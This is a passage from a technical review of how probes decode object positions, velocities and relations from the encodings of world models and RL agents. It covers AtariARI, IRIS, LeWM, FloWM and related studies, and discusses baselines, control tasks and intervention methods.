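$$\sum_t \big(y_t - w\cdot z_t - b\big)^2 + \alpha \lVert w\rVert^2$$

The second term penalises large weights, which reduces overfitting to the training frames. Only the first term grows with the number of frames, so the same $\alpha$ constrains the probe much more when there are few training frames.

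Consecutive frames look nearly identical, so the test set can contain near copies of training frames. The kitchen study did not rule this out. Putting all of an episode's frames in either the training set or the test set avoids the problem. Anand and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so near copies could remain.

The usual baselines for a probe are raw pixels, an untrained network and shuffled labels. If a probe can read a fact straight from the pixels, finding it in the network doesn't show that the network learned it. The score on an untrained network shows how much comes from the architecture alone. Shuffled labels are unrelated to the frames, so a good score on them would mean the test is faulty.

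### Twenty-two Atari games

The Atari version of this method comes from AtariARI, the set of memory labels that Anand and colleagues released in 2019. They sorted the labelled variables from 22 games into five categories: the player's position, the positions of small objects such as balls and missiles, the positions of everything else, displays such as the score and clock, and a mixed group that includes which bricks remain in Breakout.

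"Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari" compares several encoders trained on game frames without rewards or labels. One is a variational autoencoder, and another predicts the pixels of the next frame. The paper's own method, ST-DIM, learns to match patches of one frame with the same patches in the next frame and to tell them apart from patches of other frames. The comparison also includes an encoder trained directly on the labels.

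The table gives the average F1 scores on frames from random players. The majority column shows the scores of a probe that always gives the most common answer.

| Variables | Majority | Untrained | Pixel prediction | ST-DIM | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small objects' positions | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Player's position | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Other positions | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
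| Score, clock, lives | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Mixed group | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Small objects are the hardest to decode for every encoder, including the one trained on the labels. As with COBRA's object model, ignoring a few pixels barely increases the error of an encoder that learns by predicting them. ST-DIM matches each patch separately, so a patch containing a ball counts as much as any other.

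Averaged over the games, the untrained network scored 0.44, higher than the trained variational autoencoder at 0.40. The majority probe scored only 0.14, so without the untrained network as a baseline, 0.40 would have looked like a modest success.

In Boxing, an encoder can capture the on-screen clock well but the boxers' positions poorly, even though the boxers matter more for playing the game. The clock is more useful for training CPC, a contrastive method that matches whole frames, because an encoder can use the clock to identify which frames follow each other without using the boxers. CPC scored 0.79 on the clock and between 0.04 and 0.19 on the boxers' coordinates, while pixel prediction scored 0.27 on the clock and between 0.42 and 0.54 on the coordinates.

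The probe treats each of the 256 possible values of a byte as a separate class, so these F1 scores penalize a position that is one pixel off as much as one on the far side of the screen. An encoder could therefore score 0.51 on small objects and still represent their positions fairly well. The encoders were also not trained to play the games, so the benchmark measures what information an agent could get from such an encoder rather than what a trained agent has learned.

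### The ball in Breakout

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two world models for Atari. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 codes, one for each cell of a 4 by 4 grid, and a transformer predicts the codes of the next frame. DIAMOND generates the next frame by gradually removing noise from a noisy image. Zhang fitted a ridge probe to every layer, using 10,000 frames per game and the AtariARI labels.

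These are the R² values for Breakout, from the best layer of each model.

| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.9994 | 1.0000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.9989 | 0.9998 |
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |

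The probe can read the paddle and the score from the raw pixels, so its near-perfect results for them are not evidence of learning. Only the results for the ball suggest that the models learned something useful.

An R² of 0.85 sounds high, but it corresponds to a large error. The typical (root-mean-square) error is the standard deviation of the true positions, $\sigma$, times $\sqrt{1 - R^2}$. Assume that the ball is equally likely to be anywhere across the screen, which is 160 pixels wide. Then

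$$\sigma = \frac{160}{\sqrt{12}} \approx 46 \text{ pixels}, \qquad 46 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.85} \approx 18 \text{ pixels}$$

The probe is typically off by about a ninth of the screen's width for the ball. By the same calculation, its error for the paddle is about one pixel. If the ball stayed in the middle half of the screen, $\sigma$ would halve, and the error for the ball would also halve to about 9 pixels.

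Under the same assumption, always guessing the middle of the correct third of the screen would give an R² of 0.89, and guessing the middle of the correct half would give 0.75. So the probe locates the ball horizontally a little less accurately than guessing from the correct third would, and vertically less accurately than guessing from the correct half would. Zhang doesn't explain why height is so much harder to decode. One possibility is that the memory holds some value for the ball's height even when no ball is in play, in which case the label describes something that isn't on the screen.

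The ball was easier to decode in Pong, where IRIS reached 0.97 and DIAMOND 0.98. Zhang suggests this is because Pong has fewer objects and no bricks. With the same assumption about spread, those values correspond to errors of 6 to 8 pixels.

The baselines in this study are weaker than they look. A probe trained on shuffled labels can do no better than predict the mean, which gives an R² of 0, so scores around −0.5 mean that the probes fitted noise. Raw pixels make this overfitting worse, because a 64 by 64 colour image has 12,288 values and each probe had 8,000 training frames. With more frames, probes on raw pixels might have recovered the ball's position too, since on a plain background a probe could weight each pixel by its column and add up the bright ones. The untrained model is also a weak baseline, because probes on it did not recover even the paddle's position, which probes on raw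 pixels did. The results suggest that the ball's position is much easier to extract from IRIS and DIAMOND than from the image, at least with this many frames.

It is also unclear how much of this comes from learning the game's dynamics. Probes of the part of IRIS that compresses the image already score 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer adds only 0.02. In DIAMOND, which shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it again, the early stages score as low as −1.45 and the smallest layer scores highest. Zhang also changed IRIS's activations along the directions the probes had found, which gives evidence about whether the model uses this information rather than whether it contains it.

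### Pixel models and oracles, in physical units

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, trained each of three world models twice, once on images and once on the simulator's true state, and then probed both versions. The results show how what a model encodes from images differs from what an oracle trained on the true state encodes, a comparison that is rare in this literature.

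The tasks were to swing up a pendulum, to balance a pole on a moving cart, and to reach a target with a two-jointed arm. Two of the models, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, learn from reward. The third, LeWorldModel (LeWM), learns only to predict its own next encoding. The probes were small neural networks, and each episode went entirely into either the training set or the test set.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measured errors in degrees, centimetres and metres or degrees per second, which are easier to interpret than R². To compare quantities with different units, they divided each error by that of a probe trained on shuffled labels:

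$$\epsilon = 100 \times \frac{\text{mean absolute error of the probe}}{\text{mean absolute error of the shuffled-label probe}}$$

If the shuffled-label probe misplaces the cart by 40 cm on average and the model's probe by 2 cm, $\epsilon$ is 5%.

Positions and angles had errors of 0 to 7% in most conditions, with little difference between pixel models and oracles. Velocities had errors of 3 to 22%, and the oracles did much better than the pixel models. The table gives the velocity errors for the cart and pole, in percent. The last column shows the errors for pixel models that received the true velocities as an extra input.

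| Model | True state | Pixels | Pixels and true velocities |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 2.28 | 9.51 | 8.06 |
| TD-MPC2 | 1.18 | 11.45 | 1.90 |
| LeWM | 0.73 | 10.16 | 1.29 |

Pixel models need several frames to work out velocity. Cutting the input of TD-MPC2 and LeWM from three frames to one raised the velocity error to about 130%, worse than the shuffled-label probe. Giving DreamerV3 the true velocities hardly helped, and its encoding also lost more information than the others when it received the full state. A network that receives a fact as input doesn't necessarily keep it in a form that a probe can recover.

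Better decoding did not reliably increase reward. With the true velocities, LeWM's velocity error fell almost to the oracle's level, but its reward rose only from 151 to 178, while the oracle version earned 757. TD-MPC2's reward barely changed. These results come from simple scenes with at most a few moving parts, so they don't show how the models would perform with a table full of objects.

### When the probe creates the difference

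A reproduction of LeWM shows how easily a probe can make two encoders look different. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) rebuilt the model for a task in which a point moves between two rooms through a door, and probed the model's encoding for the point's position.

Singh tested two versions of the model, the second with corrected handling of images and actions, on the same 4,000 held-out frames. A ridge probe fitted on 80% of the frames and scored on the rest gave an R² of 0.9977 for the first version and 0.9971 for the corrected one. The corrections had seemed to lower R² by about five points during training, when a quick probe run after each pass through the data scored between 0.992 and 0.997 for the first version and between 0.931 and 0.953 for the corrected one.

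Singh's explanation is that the quick probe had far fewer frames, so the ridge penalty dominated the fit. The penalty may have affected the corrected encoder more, because that encoder spread its information over more independent directions (an effective rank of 68, against 19 for the other encoder), and a probe that needs many weights may lose more accuracy when the penalty shrinks them. Singh didn't test this. He also repaired a normalisation layer in both models before the common test, so the protocol may not explain the entire change.

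The corrected version's prediction loss on held-out data was 36 times lower, although the point's position was equally easy to decode from both versions. Each version was trained only once, so the size of the difference in loss is uncertain.

The kitchen study ranked three encoders by their probe scores, with gaps of 9 to 50 points. Most of those gaps are too large to be explained by a difference like Singh's, and all three encoders went through the same procedure. But comparing scores from different studies is risky, even when both are R² for the same fact.

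### Positions and relations on a robot's table

Scenes of balls and pendulums have few relations to decode. In *ALPS*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. They compared their own encoder, also called ALPS, which learns from still images and text, with fifteen public image and video encoders. None of the encoders had learned from reward or from the robot.

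The probe received the encodings of the last 16 frames and estimated each movable object's position and orientation, along with ten yes-or-no facts about which objects are on or in others. It had 2.5 million parameters, many more than a linear probe. In some tests it also received the robot's next actions and predicted the scene one or three seconds ahead.

Liu and colleagues then froze the encoders and trained robot policies on top of them by imitation. The table gives the position error for the current frame in two groups of tasks, the F1 score for "on" and "in" (averaged over present and future), and the policies' average success rate.

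| Encoder | Position, object tasks (cm) | Position, spatial tasks (cm) | "On" and "in" (F1) | Policy success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALPS | 0.89 | 1.56 | 0.874 | 83.4 |
| SigLIP 2 | 1.13 | 2.29 | 0.828 | 81.4 |
| DINOv3 | 0.91 | 1.59 | 0.894 | 79.0 |
| DINOv2 | 0.99 | 1.65 | 0.889 | 78.4 |
| C-RADIOv3 | 0.91 | 1.66 | 0.891 | 78.2 |
| CLIP | 1.09 | 2.14 | 0.849 | 75.0 |

Always guessing an object's average position gives errors of 10 to 16 cm, so every encoder preserves a good deal of information about position. Predictions of future positions are harder to judge because most objects stay where they are, so simply using their true current positions as the prediction gives an average error of only 1.5 to 4.8 cm one or three seconds ahead. For the objects that moved, this method was off by 13 to 32 cm, while the probe on ALPS was off by 3.1 to 3.4 cm.

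ALPS has the most accurate positions in the table, but three other encoders are more accurate for the relations "on" and "in". Relations evidently depend on more than the coordinates of the objects' centres. A bowl just above a plate and a bowl resting on it may differ in position by less than the probe's error.

The F1 scores for relations have no baseline. The test episodes are new, but they come from the same ten tasks per group as the training episodes. A probe could probably predict many of the relations from the task and the robot's progress, without using information about the objects. A baseline given only the task and the time would show how many relations can be predicted this way.

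SigLIP 2 has the least accurate decoding of object positions and relations in the table, but the second-best policy. Decoding accuracy also predicted success poorly in Yoon and colleagues' benchmark. The policies in the table learned from demonstrations, so an encoder that suited this method may have made up for less precise information about the objects.

### Asking an agent questions

Training a separate probe for each fact is impractical when there are thousands of possible facts. Das, Carnevale and colleagues instead trained one probe that takes an English question as an extra input (*Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*, 2020).

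Their agent explored an L-shaped room containing objects of up to 50 shapes and 10 colours. It earned a reward of 1 for each object it visited for the first time. A recurrent network carried information from step to step, and the researchers probed its internal state. Some agents were also trained to predict future observations from this state and their planned actions. In one version of this task, they had to distinguish true future observations from random ones, much as LOAD does with object patches.

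The question decoder is a second recurrent network that starts from a copy of the agent's internal state, reads the question and outputs a one-word answer. The researchers blocked the decoder's training signal from reaching the agent, so the agent couldn't learn to store facts just to help answer the questions.

The questions cover most of the facts that an oracle would receive:

- attributes ("What shape is the red object?")
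- existence ("Is there a cushion?")
- number ("How many blue objects are there?")
- comparison ("Are there the same number of tables as chairs?")
- relations ("What is the color of the chair near the table?")

The decoder's score depends on its answer at the end of the episode, when the object may be behind the agent or around the corner. This makes the test harder than decoding a ball from a frame that shows it. A failure to decode a chair's colour, for example, could mean that the agent never encoded the colour, or that it encoded the colour but did not retain it.

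Das and colleagues report that agents with predictive training learned to encode facts about objects, properties and spatial relations. They also tested the decoder on new combinations of familiar colours and shapes and concluded that the encodings have "a degree of compositionality". They used an agent trained directly to answer the questions as a reference, which serves the same purpose as the encoder trained on labels in AtariARI.

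A decoder may score well on questions that mention a relation between objects without using that relation. If a room has only one chair, the decoder can name the colour of "the chair near the table" without any information about the table. The relation matters only when there are several chairs. Each type of question also needs its own baseline, because guessing is right far more often on yes-or-no questions than on questions with ten possible colours.

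### Agents that learn to find things

Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022), in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, probed two kinds of agent in AI2-THOR, the simulator that contains the toast kitchen. One kind had to find a named object, and the other had to reach a point whose distance and direction it received at every step. Each agent trained for 300 million steps.

Half the agents used a fixed image network pretrained on photographs, and the other half trained an image encoder from scratch using only the reward. The second group provides some of the best evidence of what reward alone can teach an encoder, because the kitchen study never probed its reward-only agent.

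Dwivedi and colleagues probed the 512 numbers in each agent's recurrent memory for the target's distance, direction and visibility, the agent's distance from its starting point, which nearby places it could reach without hitting an obstacle, and whether it had visited a place before. Trained agents rarely collide or retrace their steps, so their own paths would have given few examples of either. The researchers therefore had people steer through the rooms, exploring and making deliberate mistakes, then fed the resulting images to every agent.

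The probes were gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees and can find nonlinear relationships. The baselines were the same networks with an untrained memory. For the version whose image network was trained on photographs, the baseline included that trained network, so any improvement over the baseline has to come from training the memory.

The agents that looked for objects encoded which places they could reach and where they had been. Those that headed for a point encoded their progress towards it and relied less on the camera. The second result is unsurprising because those agents receive their distance to the target as a number. The probe could have decoded that information from the input, as with the paddle in Breakout.

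Dwivedi and colleagues used SHAP to find which units in the agents held information about the target. SHAP estimates how much each unit contributes to a probe's prediction by averaging the effect of adding it to different subsets of the other units. The information was concentrated in about 50 of the 512 units in the object-seeking agents and in 5 in the point-seeking agents. In one object-seeking agent, a single unit was negative when the target was about 3 metres away and positive when it was about 1 metre away. Researchers can use results like these to choose which units to examine when inspecting an agent.

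### Which facts are easiest to recover

Position is the only kind of fact that enough of these studies measured to allow a comparison. The studies report scores in different units, but each score can be roughly converted into an error as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average position. For R², that fraction is $\sqrt{1 - R^2}$.

| What the probe located | Network | Error relative to guessing the average |
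|---|---|---|
| Cart, pole, pendulum and arm | DreamerV3, TD-MPC2, LeWM | 0–7% in most conditions |
| Paddle in Breakout | IRIS | 2% |
| Point in two rooms | LeWM, in Singh's reproduction | 5% |
| Household objects | ALPS | 6–16% |
| Ball in Pong | DIAMOND, IRIS | 14%, 17% |
| Coloured shapes | SLATE, in Yoon and colleagues' benchmark | 35% |
| Ball in Breakout, horizontal | IRIS, DIAMOND | 39%, 44% |
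| Ball in Breakout, vertical | IRIS, DIAMOND | 65%, 66% |

The comparison is approximate because the probes differ in size and some studies average absolute errors while others average squared ones. Still, as in AtariARI, large objects that are always in view are generally easy to locate, while small, fast ones such as the ball are hard. This is a problem for anyone inspecting an agent, because the ball is usually what the agent most needs to respond to.

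Object properties can be decoded accurately when they are visible and the training task depends on them. LOAD's encoder scored 98.6% on properties such as on and off, and an object's colour could be decoded correctly from SLATE's vectors 99.1% of the time. Velocity is harder to recover from pixels.

Studies give object categories less attention than their importance to an oracle warrants. Probing for "the ball's position" already presupposes that there is a ball and which object it is. The kitchen study, one of the studies that tested category directly, found it the hardest of LOAD's three kinds of fact to decode, at 88.6%, perhaps because choosing among many categories is harder than answering yes or no.

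The evidence on relations is limited to being inside something, being on or in a particular object, and being near a particular object. LOAD scored 94.3% on being inside something, but it didn't have to identify the container. Liu and colleagues required the probe to distinguish between specific pairs of objects. ALPS reached an F1 of 0.874 on this task, but its encoder had never been part of an agent that learned from reward.

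## What a probe score does and does not show

In the kitchen, probes recovered containment from LOAD's encoder with a score of 94.3%. The score could be high because the probe learned to compute containment itself. Even if the encoder's output already represents containment, the agent may not use this information, or may benefit little from it. Researchers have studied these possibilities mostly in language models, image encoders and world models, and less often in trained agents.

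### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a way to measure how much a probe can do by itself. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the vector that a language model, ELMo, produces for it. They then built a control task from the same sentences by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so "toaster" might always be labelled a verb. Grammar doesn't help with these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which label goes with which word.

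Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity. The table gives their results in percent.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The largest probe gained 0.1 points on the real task, but it learned random labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which encoding looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

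Control tasks always give the same word the same label, so a probe that can memorize these labels can also predict them in new sentences. Even a huge probe can't predict the shuffled labels in the Atari and physics studies on new frames.

The control should match whatever shortcut might raise the probe's score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studied language models, where the likely shortcut was how far the model had got in its reasoning, so one control shuffled the true labels among states from the same point in the reasoning. Shuffling labels among frames from the same stage of the same task would be a suitable control for the robot scenes of Liu and colleagues.

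Not everyone accepts selectivity as a measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, which made it seem the least selective in the study, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether control accuracy is due to the probe alone. Labels are easy to memorise when each vector clearly identifies its word, so part of the control score may be due to the encoding. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels could be sent to someone who already has the encodings. Memorised labels take more bits to send than labels that follow a simple pattern. Control tasks are still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks' internals, presents them as a baseline for probe accuracy.

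### Two probes for one memory

The choice of probe made a large difference in a test of FloWM, a world model designed to remember objects the camera no longer shows (Lillemark, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Flow Equivariant World Models*). In *Grid or Nodes?*, McMillen and Yilmaz (2026) read FloWM's memory with two probes and compared the results with those of a tracker that receives object information from the simulator.

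The test takes place in a simulated room whose floor is a grid of cells. Six coloured blocks slide across it, one cell per step, and bounce off the walls. An agent moves around and sees part of the room through a camera. FloWM receives 70 frames along with the agent's actions, then 70 more actions without frames. At each of these later steps, the probe must predict the exact cell each block is in. Random guesses would be right less than 0.1% of the time.

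FloWM's memory consists of five copies of a map of the floor, each 33 by 33 cells and centred on the agent. One copy is for blocks at rest, and the other four are for the four directions of movement. Each cell holds 256 learned features per copy. At every step the model shifts each copy by that copy's velocity, so the features that describe a block move with it while it is out of view. A learned layer mixes the copies, which lets a block's features switch from one copy to another when the block bounces.

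No number in this memory gives a block's position, so researchers need a probe to find it. The smaller probe has 1,282 parameters and applies the same linear function to each cell separately, so it can find a block only if the memory stores that block in the block's own cell. The larger probe is a convolutional network that takes the whole memory as input. It has about 7 million parameters for each block colour, more than half as many as FloWM.

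For blocks within the camera's field of view, the probes did about equally well, at 95.7% and 96.5%. For blocks out of view, the single-cell probe found 66.1% and the convolutional probe 88.6%. So about a quarter of the larger probe's out-of-view successes depend on something the smaller one can't do. The mixing layer may have moved some of a block's features into the next cell, or the features in the right cell may need to be combined nonlinearly. McMillen and Yilmaz note that their probes differ in both reach and capacity, so the comparison can't separate these explanations. A linear probe that also takes the neighbouring cells as input would help separate them.

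The larger probe did not invent the positions, though. Its only input is the memory, so its answers can't contain more information about the blocks than the memory does. If $Y$ is a block's true position, $Z$ the memory and $\hat Y$ the probe's answer, then

$$I(Y;\hat Y) \le I(Y;Z)$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. This is the best reply to the worry that a probe does the work itself, provided the researchers score it on new data. When McMillen and Yilmaz trained probes on videos with a wider range of velocities, the probes found 93% of blocks in their training videos and only 6.2% in new ones.

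However, a representation can contain a fact without making it usable. A camera image of a toaster contains the toaster's position, but the pixels don't represent it in a useful form. The position is useful only if the rest of the network can extract it. FloWM's decoder combines information from many cells, so it may be able to use a position spread over two of them even though the single-cell probe misses it.

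A probe's score can rise even when the memory gains no information. During the steps without frames, FloWM predicts the image and writes it back into the cells in view. When a block entered the field of view during these steps, the convolutional probe's accuracy rose from 89.6% to 94.2%. McMillen and Yilmaz attribute the rise to this rewriting, which uses only what the memory already contains.

### The tracker's advantage

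The tracker is the study's oracle. The simulator gives it the outline of each visible block, the block's position with an error of about one pixel, and the location of the walls. The tracker stores each block's position and velocity as numbers, so it needs no probe, though scoring still relies on the simulator to match tracks to blocks. While a block is out of view, the tracker moves it at its estimated velocity, then corrects the estimate when the block is visible again.

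The tracker found 90.8% of blocks out of view, 2 points more than FloWM with the convolutional probe and 25 points more than FloWM with the single-cell probe. The choice of probe therefore largely determines how far the learned memory seems to fall short of the oracle. McMillen and Yilmaz don't count the 2-point difference as a win, because they had to rebuild the convolutional probe from its published description. Their version scored 90% over all blocks, while Lillemark and colleagues reported 96% for the original.

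The oracle's high score also depends on an assumption about speed. Blocks in this test move at either 0 or 1 cell per step along each axis, and the tracker rounds its velocity estimates to one of these values. Without the rounding, it found only 47.1% of the blocks that were out of view. An error of 0.02 cells per step shifts the predicted position by half a cell after 25 steps, which can be enough to predict the wrong cell. With exact positions instead of slightly noisy ones, the tracker scored 93.7% without rounding.

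McMillen and Yilmaz tested what happens when such assumptions fail by letting blocks move diagonally or at two cells per step. The table gives the percentage of out-of-view blocks found in these videos.

| Memory | Along one axis, one cell per step | Diagonal, one cell per step on each axis | Two cells per step on some axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| FloWM as released | 72.7 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| FloWM after further training on these videos | 39.1 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
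| Tracker limited to speeds of 0 or 1 | 89.9 | 93.1 | 4.9 |
| Tracker also allowed a speed of 2 | 91.0 | 94.1 | 93.9 |
| Tracker, no speed assumption | 47.1 | 54.2 | 59.5 |

FloWM has no copy of the map that moves diagonally, and it lost nearly all blocks that moved diagonally. The unchanged tracker kept them because it handles each axis separately, but it lost the faster blocks until it was allowed a speed of 2. On those faster blocks, making a wrong assumption about motion gave much worse results than making no assumption.

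A low probe score can be misleading too. The probe for the released model was trained on the original videos, so it might have misread unfamiliar patterns in the memory even if the blocks' positions were still there. FloWM's predicted frames can be checked without a probe. Their error was 23 times higher on the new videos, so the model did have trouble following the blocks.

The tracker isn't an upper limit either. It couldn't estimate the velocity of a block it had seen only once. After 100 or more steps it found 0.6% of such blocks, compared with 30.2% for FloWM, which seems to infer a block's direction from a single sighting. McMillen and Yilmaz haven't identified the cue FloWM uses.

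### Linear probes on random features

Many researchers prefer linear probes because large probes are hard to interpret. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) argues that success with a linear probe is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a network computes enough random nonlinear features of its input, some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth function. In the paper's simulation, a linear probe recovered two underlying facts almost perfectly from an untrained network with only about 100 features.

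They therefore also run the prediction in reverse and ask how much of the encoding the facts explain. With encoding $f$, facts $z$ and the best linear map $W$ and constant $\mu$,

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f - Wz - \mu \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f - \mathbb{E}f \rVert^2}$$

Suppose an encoding has 100 numbers that vary equally and independently. One is the distance to the toaster, and the other 99 are unrelated to it. A probe recovers the distance perfectly, so the ordinary R² is 1, but the distance explains only 1% of the encoding's variation, so the reverse R² is 0.01.

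Kutluozen and colleagues applied both measures to DINOv3, one of the image encoders that Liu and colleagues compared on robot scenes. In drawings of four people and two animals, a linear probe recovered the positions with an R² of 0.88, while the reverse R² was 0.18. An untrained copy of the network scored 0.33 and 0.02. Choosing the ridge penalty by cross-validation doubled the untrained copy's forward score to 0.66, so the apparent benefit of training depends on how carefully researchers fit the probe to the untrained network. The benefit was clearest for the animals, which are small and which the untrained network encoded poorly.

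They also trained probes on scenes in one drawing style and tested them on scenes in another. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65, so the directions that encode position transferred only partly to the new style.

A low reverse R² doesn't mean that a fact is unimportant. The ball in Pong covers a few pixels, and it could account for 1% of the variation in an encoding that still contains everything the policy needs. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure underrates facts stored in directions with little variation. For someone inspecting an agent, their results are mainly a reason to retest a probe when the scenes change, and to expect that most of the encoding describes something other than the probed fact.

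### Shifting the ball inside IRIS

A fact can be easy to decode and have no effect on what the network does. To test this in IRIS, one of the two Atari world models from the probing study, Zhang changed the activations directly. A linear probe's weights define a direction in the encoding, and moving along it changes the probe's answer. Zhang normalised these weights to a unit vector $\hat w$ and shifted the activations $h$ in the model's layer 5 by varying amounts $\alpha$:

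$$h' = h + \alpha\,\hat w$$

IRIS predicts a probability for each possible code in the next frame. Zhang used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much the shift changed these probabilities. It is 0 if nothing changes and grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more. The size of the shift correlated with the size of the change at 0.97 for the ball's horizontal position, its vertical position and the paddle. Zhang concludes that the model uses these encodings to make its predictions.

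The correlation is much weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly any direction would produce one like it. For small changes, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift:

$$D(\alpha) \approx c\,\alpha^2$$

The constant $c$ depends on how sensitive the model is to that direction. With shifts of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, the changes are in the ratio 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16, and their correlation with the shifts is 0.96 for any $c$ above zero. Showing that the ball's direction is special would require comparing the size of its effect with that of random directions of the same length, and Zhang reports no such comparison.

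The study also does not report whether the predicted ball moved as intended. The KL divergence would rise if the ball moved five pixels to the right, vanished, or stayed put while the bricks changed. IRIS can turn its predicted codes into an image, so a researcher could shift the encoding enough to change the probe's output by five pixels, then measure where the ball appears in the image.

Zhang also found that a shift of 40 changed the predictions about 16 times as much for the paddle as for the ball, and suggests that the model relies more on the paddle. But the same shift can represent different distances for the two objects. If $w$ is a probe's original weight vector, a shift of $\alpha$ changes the probe's reading by $\alpha\lVert w \rVert$, so a shift of 40 might change the paddle's decoded position by many pixels and the ball's by very few. A fair comparison would shift both positions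 by the same number of pixels.

In another test, Zhang replaced each of the 16 codes that make up a frame in turn. This design is better because each code serves as a comparison for the others. Replacing the code for the area with the score and some of the bricks had the largest effect, changing about half of the model's predicted codes. But that code may contain many facts, so the test can't show which of them the model used. Both experiments also measure the world model's predictions rather than an agent's actions.

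### Deleting a fact

Researchers can remove the probe's direction from an encoding and check whether performance drops. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that removing the direction often leaves the information in the encoding. Suppose an encoding stores the state of the toaster's switch twice, as $(y, y)$, where $y$ is 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", and the probe reads the first number. Deleting that number leaves $(0, y)$, and a newly trained probe can read the second number just as well.

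Suppose an encoding stores the fact that the toaster is on in two numbers, and the one the probe reads is deleted. The agent's behaviour will change if its policy also reads that number, even though the encoding still contains the fact, but not if the policy reads only the other number, even though the agent may depend on the fact. So neither result shows whether the agent needs this fact. In the real cases, too, the information remained after the deletion. In a small model trained to track whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s, a probe's accuracy was 0.987 before the deletion, and a new probe's accuracy was 0.988 after it.

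The remedy is to delete a direction, train a new probe, delete its direction too, and continue until no linear probe beats chance. Jiang compared the resulting loss of accuracy with the loss from deleting the same number of random directions. On the odd-or-even task and one that involved combining permutations, deleting a single direction had removed at most 4.9% of the accuracy above chance. Deleting directions repeatedly removed between 78% and 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and network, although probes could still recover some information in most of them. Random deletions removed at most 3.9%, so the models did need information that had looked unnecessary when only a single direction was deleted.

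The comparison with removing random directions matters because deleting enough of an encoding impairs performance on almost any task. On a task that involved counting brackets, removing 100 random directions out of 128 reduced a transformer's above-chance accuracy by 59%.

These models were trained to output the same fact the probes tested for, so it isn't surprising that they used it. An agent isn't rewarded for reporting where the ball is, and it may have learned to play without using that fact. The method would still work for agents, which have many opportunities to store a fact more than once. For example, whether a toaster is lit might be stored in both the toaster's slot and the slot for the worktop it illuminates.

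### Equal decoding and unequal success

A system may encode a fact in an inconvenient form even when it uses that fact. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of LeWM, the world model in Singh's reproduction, on PushT, a task of pushing a block to a given position and angle. The first version had no extra training task. The second also learned to infer the action that led from one frame to the next. The third, DA-LeWM, learned this and also learned to predict a demonstrator's actions on the way to a goal. The fourth had all of these tasks and also learned to predict rough stand-ins for reward and value. The last version lacked the part of the training that stops the encodings from becoming nearly identical.

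The table gives the R² of a linear probe for the simulator's true state, the rank correlation described below, and the success rate in percent, with the standard deviation over three evaluation seeds.

| Version | State R² | Rank correlation | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.90 | 0.28 | 49.3 ± 12.2 |
| With inferred actions | 0.89 | 0.42 | 64.0 ± 7.2 |
| With all extra tasks | 0.89 | 0.41 | 71.3 ± 4.2 |
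| DA-LeWM | 0.90 | 0.41 | 92.7 ± 1.2 |
| Without protection against collapse | −6.14 | 0.03 | 2.0 ± 2.0 |

The first four versions have almost the same R², but their success rates differ by up to 43 points. The probe did identify the collapsed version, which almost never succeeded. A probe can therefore show that important information is missing, but it may not help to choose between models that all have it.

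These systems choose actions with a planner rather than a learned policy. Given a picture of the goal, the planner tries 300 sequences of actions in the world model. It keeps the 30 whose predicted final encodings are closest to the goal's encoding, generates similar sequences and repeats the process. The planner measures the distance between encodings without reweighting the numbers in them, while a probe can give each number whatever weight works best.

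Suppose an encoding has two numbers: the block's distance from its goal and ten times the gripper's distance from its goal, both in centimetres. Plan A leaves the block at its goal and the gripper 1 cm off, so its encoding is 10 units from the goal's encoding. Plan B leaves the gripper at its goal and the block 5 cm off, so its encoding is 5 units away. The planner chooses B, although a probe would recover both distances perfectly by dividing the second number by 10.

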